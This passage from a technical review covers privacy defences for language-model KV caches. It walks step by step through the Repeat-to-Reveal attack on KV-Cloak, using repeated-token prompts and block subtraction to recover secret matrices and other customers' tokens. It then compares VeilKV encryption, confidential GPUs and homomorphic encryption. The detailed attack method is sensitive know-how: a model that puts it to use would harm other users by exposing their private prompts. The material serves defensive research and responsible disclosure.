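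The delay also matters less if nobody is waiting for the result. LMCache encrypts a cache as it moves from host memory to remote storage, and Cao expects the slower storage to hide most of the encryption time. However, the copies in GPU and host memory remain unencrypted, so an operator who can read host memory could still read the cache.

### The security claim

Luo and colleagues base KV-Cloak's resistance to chosen inputs on the number of ways to shuffle a block. A block of $b$ tokens has $b!$ possible orders. For the usual 16 tokens, that is

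$$16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13} \approx 2^{44}$$

This gives 44 bits of uncertainty, compared with 128 bits for the shortest standard AES key. An attacker testing a billion orders per second could try them all in less than six hours. Larger blocks give much more uncertainty, about 118 bits for 32 tokens and 296 for 64.

Trying every order would still be harder than the figure for one block suggests, because solving for $S$ and $M$ takes several blocks, each with its own shuffle, and the attacker would have to guess all the shuffles together. But the count applies only to attacks that try every order, and in November 2026 Yi and colleagues refuted the security claim with an attack that works without doing so.

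## Breaking the disguise, and replacing it with encryption (Repeat-to-Reveal and VeilKV)

KV-Cloak protects the secret matrices it reuses by putting the rows of each cache block in a new random order. Yi and colleagues found that this order hardly matters when a prompt repeats a single token. Their attack, Repeat-to-Reveal, uses such prompts to expose the matrices, then uses the matrices to read other customers' blocks. They also built a replacement called VeilKV, which uses standard encryption.

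### A prompt that shuffling barely changes

A prompt that repeats one token fills a first-layer block with identical value rows, which shuffling can't change. KV-Cloak therefore adds a secret mask to make the rows differ, but the released code puts the mask in only one row, so it marks that row.

Take a block of three tokens. Let $w$ be the repeated token's value vector after the secret matrix $M$ has transformed it, and let $a$ be the marker. Three rows have $3! = 6$ possible orders, but the result is always one of these:

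$$\begin{pmatrix} w+a \\ w \\ w \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} w \\ w+a \\ w \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} w \\ w \\ w+a \end{pmatrix}$$

A block of $b$ tokens has $b!$ orders but only $b$ distinct results. For the usual block of 16 tokens, this reduces the attacker's uncertainty from 44 bits to 4. Larger blocks hardly help, because a block of 32 tokens leaves only 5 bits of uncertainty, compared with 118 if every order gave a distinct result.

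KV-Cloak then multiplies the block by the secret matrix $S$, which mixes the rows. Let $s_j$ be column $j$ of $S$. If the marker is in row $j$, the stored block is

$$C_j = u\,w^{\top} + s_j\,a^{\top}, \qquad u = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$$

The position of the marker affects only the second term.

### Subtracting two stored blocks

The attacker reads the blocks that their own prompt produced and subtracts one from another:

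$$C_1 - C_2 = (s_1 - s_2)\,a^{\top}$$

The repeated text cancels, and only the secrets remain. For example, with two numbers per row, the stored blocks and their difference might be

$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 9 & 3 \\ 9 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -7 & -6 \\ 13 & 6 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_1 - C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ -4 & -3 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the difference is a multiple of $(4, 3)$, so the marker is too. By default, the columns of $S$ are perpendicular and have length one, so $s_1 - s_2$ always has length $\sqrt 2$. The squares of the numbers in the difference add up to 450, so the marker has length $\sqrt{450}/\sqrt 2 = 15$. Its entries are positive, so it is $(12, 9)$.

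The other secrets follow in four steps:

1. The attacker multiplies a stored block by a vector at right angles to the marker, such as $(3, -4)$. This removes the marker and leaves $(3, 15, 3)$, a multiple of $u$. Since $u$ has length $\sqrt 3$, it must be $(\tfrac13, \tfrac53, \tfrac13)$ or its negative.
2. The attacker calculates $w^{\top} = (u^{\top}C_1 - a^{\top})/3 = (3, 0)$. The negative of $u$ would give $(-11, -6)$, which is too long, because $M$ only rotates vectors and the attacker knows the original length from the public model.
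3. Subtracting $u\,w^{\top}$ from each stored block leaves $s_j\,a^{\top}$, which gives the columns of $S$. The first is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.
4. The attacker compares $w$ with the token's original value vector. If that was $(0, 3)$, $M$ turned it by 90 degrees. Real vectors have many such pairs of numbers, and each reveals one of $M$'s secret angles.

The last step relies on $M$ rotating numbers only in fixed pairs. Only keys need this restriction, because of the rotary position embedding, but the released code also applies it to values. With an unrestricted matrix, one repeated token would not be enough, but an attacker who already knew $S$ and $a$ could get more equations by repeating other tokens. The attack doesn't work directly on keys, because the rotary embedding gives a repeated token a different key at each position.

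### Collecting every state

The attacker can't choose which row gets the marker, so they must read blocks until it has appeared in every position. If each position is equally likely, the expected number of blocks is

$$b\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1b\right)$$

For $b = 16$ this is about 54 blocks, or 866 tokens. The attacker can also collect the blocks over several shorter prompts.

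Yi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 100 different sets of secrets. The model has two key-value heads, and the attacker needed all 16 states from both. Calibration never worked with prompts of 512 tokens or fewer. It worked in 60 of 100 trials at 1,024 tokens and in all 100 at 2,048. Every trial that collected all the states succeeded. A full calibration took about one to two seconds on the two models they timed, excluding model loading.

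Rounding makes stored blocks differ slightly even when the marker is in the same row. The states could still be told apart, because the smallest distance between blocks from different states was more than 1,300 times the largest distance between blocks from the same state.

### Reading customers' blocks

The attacker doesn't know where the marker is in a customer's block, so they try all 16 positions. For each one, they subtract the marker, undo $S$ and $M$, and compare the resulting rows with a table of value vectors for every token in the vocabulary. The correct position gives the closest matches. The rows are still shuffled, so the attacker learns the block's tokens and their counts (a token multiset) but not their order.

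Yi and colleagues attacked 3,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, on eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered 100 percent of the token multisets. They tested only complete blocks, which left out up to 15 tokens at the end of each prompt. For the largest model, they ran only the first layer. On smaller sets of prompts, the attack worked equally well with $M$ folded into the model's weights, with KV-Cloak's optional scaling, and on caches from a running vLLM server.

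They used Qwen2.5-0.5B to search for the most likely order of the tokens in each block. On 602 of the prompts, the search placed 28.6 percent of tokens in the right position, compared with 7.7 percent for a random order within each block. It reconstructed only one prompt exactly. On average, the reconstructed texts scored 0.947 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. But randomly ordered tokens already scored 0.817, so much of the similarity came from the words alone.

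A stronger language model could probably do better than one with half a billion parameters. Yi and colleagues had two GPT models, Sol and Luna, reconstruct four prompts, and none of the reconstructions was exact. But they gave the models one combined list of tokens per prompt, without the block boundaries, which made the task harder.

An attacker can identify some secrets from their tokens without knowing the tokens' order. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial requests containing items such as passwords, card numbers and postal addresses. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had 100 candidates for the secret. The true value ranked first in 95 cases and tied with one other candidate in five, so the expected accuracy was 97.5 percent. The ties occurred when two candidates contained the same tokens in a different order. Without the recovered tokens, accuracy was 1 percent, the same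 as guessing.

An attacker without a list of candidates would have to work out the order. For a four-digit code in which each digit is a separate token, that leaves up to 24 possibilities, and more if the block contains other digits.

### Changing the secrets

The attacker must have access to protected blocks from both their own prompts and the victim's, and KV-Cloak must have used the same $S$, $M$ and marker for both. The company that runs a storage pool could meet these conditions by signing up as a customer. The attacker also needs the model's weights, and the method works only on first-layer values, because deeper values also depend on the surrounding text.

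KV-Cloak's released code creates the secrets on first use and reuses them for all later blocks. Yi and colleagues tested this code, not a commercial service, and they didn't measure how often customers would have the same secrets in practice. They sent a detailed report on 3 November 2026 to the developers, who confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November.

When Yi and colleagues replaced all the secrets, the attacker's old calibration recovered only 0.4 percent of tokens, but a new calibration recovered 100 percent. Since calibration takes seconds, changing the secrets once a day would give little protection. The server would have to use separate secrets for each customer or request, which is difficult when $M$ is folded into the weights, because all requests in a batch normally use the same weights. Changing only $S$ and the marker reduced the old calibration's success to 1.7 percent, but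 this leaves $M$ open to other attacks.

Even frequent changes may not hide the text completely. Rotating a block's rows and columns doesn't change the eigenvalues of $VV^{\top}$, where $V$ is the matrix of the block's value vectors. These eigenvalues reflect how the rows relate to each other, and an attacker can calculate them for any candidate text and compare them with the block's. Yi and colleagues tried this, without calibration, on a variant that used secret rotations and scaling. Given 100 candidates, they identified the right text for 43 percent of blocks on one model and 67 percent on another.

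### PermLLM and the scheme of Thomas and colleagues

Yi and colleagues also tested repeated tokens on two other schemes that rely on shuffling: PermLLM, a 2024 method for running a model on private data, and a sequence-permutation scheme implemented by Thomas and colleagues.

Each test prompt consisted of a start-of-text token followed by many copies of one token. In Thomas and colleagues' scheme, only the start token's row visibly moved, so 1,024 random shuffles produced only $b$ different outputs. PermLLM also shuffles the numbers within each row, and its 512 outputs all differed. But after Yi and colleagues sorted the numbers in each row, only $b$ arrangements remained.

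The tests confirm that repeated text makes most shuffles indistinguishable in both schemes. They don't show that an attacker could use this to recover either scheme's secrets or a customer's text. The attack on KV-Cloak also depends on that scheme's marker and reused matrices, and an attacker would need a separate recovery method for each of the other schemes.

### VeilKV

VeilKV encrypts the cache's bytes with AES-128 in counter mode. The cipher encrypts a series of counter values to produce a keystream of random-looking bits, which VeilKV combines with the cache bit by bit. It combines identical rows with different parts of the keystream, so their encrypted versions look unrelated.

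Counter mode has a weakness similar to the one in KV-Cloak. If a server encrypted two caches with the same keystream, an attacker could combine the encrypted versions to cancel out the keystream. VeilKV therefore gives each request a unique number and keeps a permanent record to prevent reuse.

VeilKV also adds an authentication tag, a keyed checksum that reveals any change to the encrypted data. A trusted component checks the tag before decrypting anything. Yi and colleagues tried 493,640 times to alter stored data or use it for the wrong customer, model or request, and VeilKV rejected every attempt. It also restored caches byte for byte, which KV-Cloak can't always do because of rounding.

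Customers can still share text that the operator has marked as public. VeilKV stores a public prefix once and ties the private text after it to a particular customer and request. Each tag also covers the previous block's tag, so nobody can attach private blocks to a different prefix without being detected. As with SafeKV and late salting, the operator must correctly decide which text is public.

Yi and colleagues timed VeilKV with Llama-3.1-8B and 32-bit caches. For prompts of about 32 to 767 tokens, it took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 milliseconds to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 32 milliseconds to protect a cache and 51 to restore it across these lengths. VeilKV was therefore slightly faster at restoring caches for the shortest prompts, but took about ten times as long for the longest.

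Encryption probably accounts for little of that time. The longest prompts had caches of 134 to 201 MB, so VeilKV protected them at roughly 0.3 GB per second. A single processor core with AES instructions can encrypt more than ten times as fast. VeilKV's times also include authentication and moving the data between the GPU and the main processor. An optimised version could be much faster.

VeilKV stores its keys and decrypts the cache on the main processor, so that processor must be trusted. If the operator can read the processor's memory, the encryption doesn't protect the text. The prototype only simulates the hardware that would guard the keys, and it assumes nobody can restore an older copy of its record of request numbers. The GPU must also be trusted, because it receives the cache in plaintext.

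### Confidential GPUs

Confidential computing can extend a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU. The GPU then blocks the host from its memory, and the system encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU. Before sending a prompt, the customer can check a hardware-signed report of which software is running, a step called remote attestation.

*The Serialized Bridge* explains that NVIDIA protects GPU memory with access controls, not encryption, so calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from moving data. The paper measured a throughput loss of 13 to 27 percent on NVIDIA's B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the B200 with well-configured software, but 34 to 39 percent with unmodified SGLang on one model. Both papers come from companies that work on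 confidential computing, and neither tests whether the protection holds.

Software causes much of the difference. Serving systems save time by copying small pieces of data to and from the GPU while it calculates. In confidential mode these copies have to wait for each other, so overlapping them with calculation can slow the server down. Switching off one scheduling option in vLLM recovered 57 percent of the loss for one model on the B300.

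Moving a KV cache takes longer because it involves much more data. On the B300, confidential mode reduced the transfer speed to the GPU from 55 to 11 GB per second. At those speeds, a 2,000-token cache for Llama-3.1-8B would take about 24 milliseconds to load instead of 5. In a test that reloaded a saved cache of 1.1 GiB for each request, the time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off the same scheduling option reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

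A server can also move less data by saving only the blocks it has seen at least twice, which on another GPU cut the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that moves caches from the GPU to protected host memory, where they don't need separate encryption. This would hide a cache from the operator whom Luo and colleagues describe, as long as there is enough protected memory and the cache never leaves it.

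Confidential computing stops the host's operator from reading prompts, responses and caches, but a customer can still time a shared prefix cache, because the server inside the protected area answers sooner when it finds a match. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) therefore lists resistance to side channels as a separate goal from confidentiality. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts precise GPU timers and profiling tools, which would hinder a spy on the same chip, but programs that share the chip's components would still slow each other down.

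Servers with several B300 GPUs have another gap, because host software controls how data travels between the GPUs and a customer can't verify that software or its routing settings through attestation.

### Computing on encrypted text

With homomorphic encryption, only the customer can decrypt the prompt and the result, so nobody has to trust the server's hardware to keep them secret. The KV cache stays encrypted while the model uses it, so copying it reveals no text.

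The main schemes for language models use a method called CKKS, which can pack 32,768 numbers into one encrypted message. Each multiplication uses up some of the message's capacity for further calculation. When that capacity runs out, the server must restore it with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) developed a way to add each new token's encrypted keys and values to the cache without recomputing the rest. They estimate that Llama-3-8B would take 1.61 minutes per output token on an A100, and that bootstrapping would take up more than half of that time. The encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes up about 17 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for an ordinary one. The model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form this method needs.

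The true time may be longer. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with Cachemir's, reimplemented Cachemir and estimated that it takes 8.16 minutes per token for a 512-token context on an A100. ROSETTA's own system took 5.18 minutes by using a second encryption method for some calculations that CKKS handles poorly. Both papers add up the measured times of individual steps. At 5.18 minutes per token, a 250-token answer would take more than 21 hours.

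Processing a prompt is also slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds to process 128 private tokens with Llama-3-8B on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each output token under encryption, so the customer can stay offline until the answer is ready. The system took 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a far smaller model. Forough and colleagues put the general overhead of computing on encrypted or secret-shared data at 100 to 10,000 times, which they consider impractical for interactive use of large models.

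Homomorphic encryption would also block most of the side channels. The server can't compare one customer's encrypted prompt with another's, so it has no shared prefix to reuse. It also can't skip tokens based on their content, so its memory accesses don't depend on the words. The server would still learn roughly how long the text is. Cachemir assumes the server follows the protocol, so it doesn't protect against one that deliberately computes a wrong answer.

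The table compares the four approaches. The last two columns follow from how each one works, not from attack tests.

| Defence | Operator reads stored caches | Operator reads memory in use | Customer times a shared cache | Program shares the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak, released code | Fails if the operator can also submit prompts | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| VeilKV | Protected while the keys stay secret | Needs trusted hardware | Protects only text marked private | Not protected |
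| Confidential GPU | Protected if caches stay in protected memory or leave it encrypted | Protected | Not protected | Blocks reading, but timing signals may remain |
| Homomorphic encryption | Protected | Protected | Protected, because customers share nothing | Protects the words but not the length |
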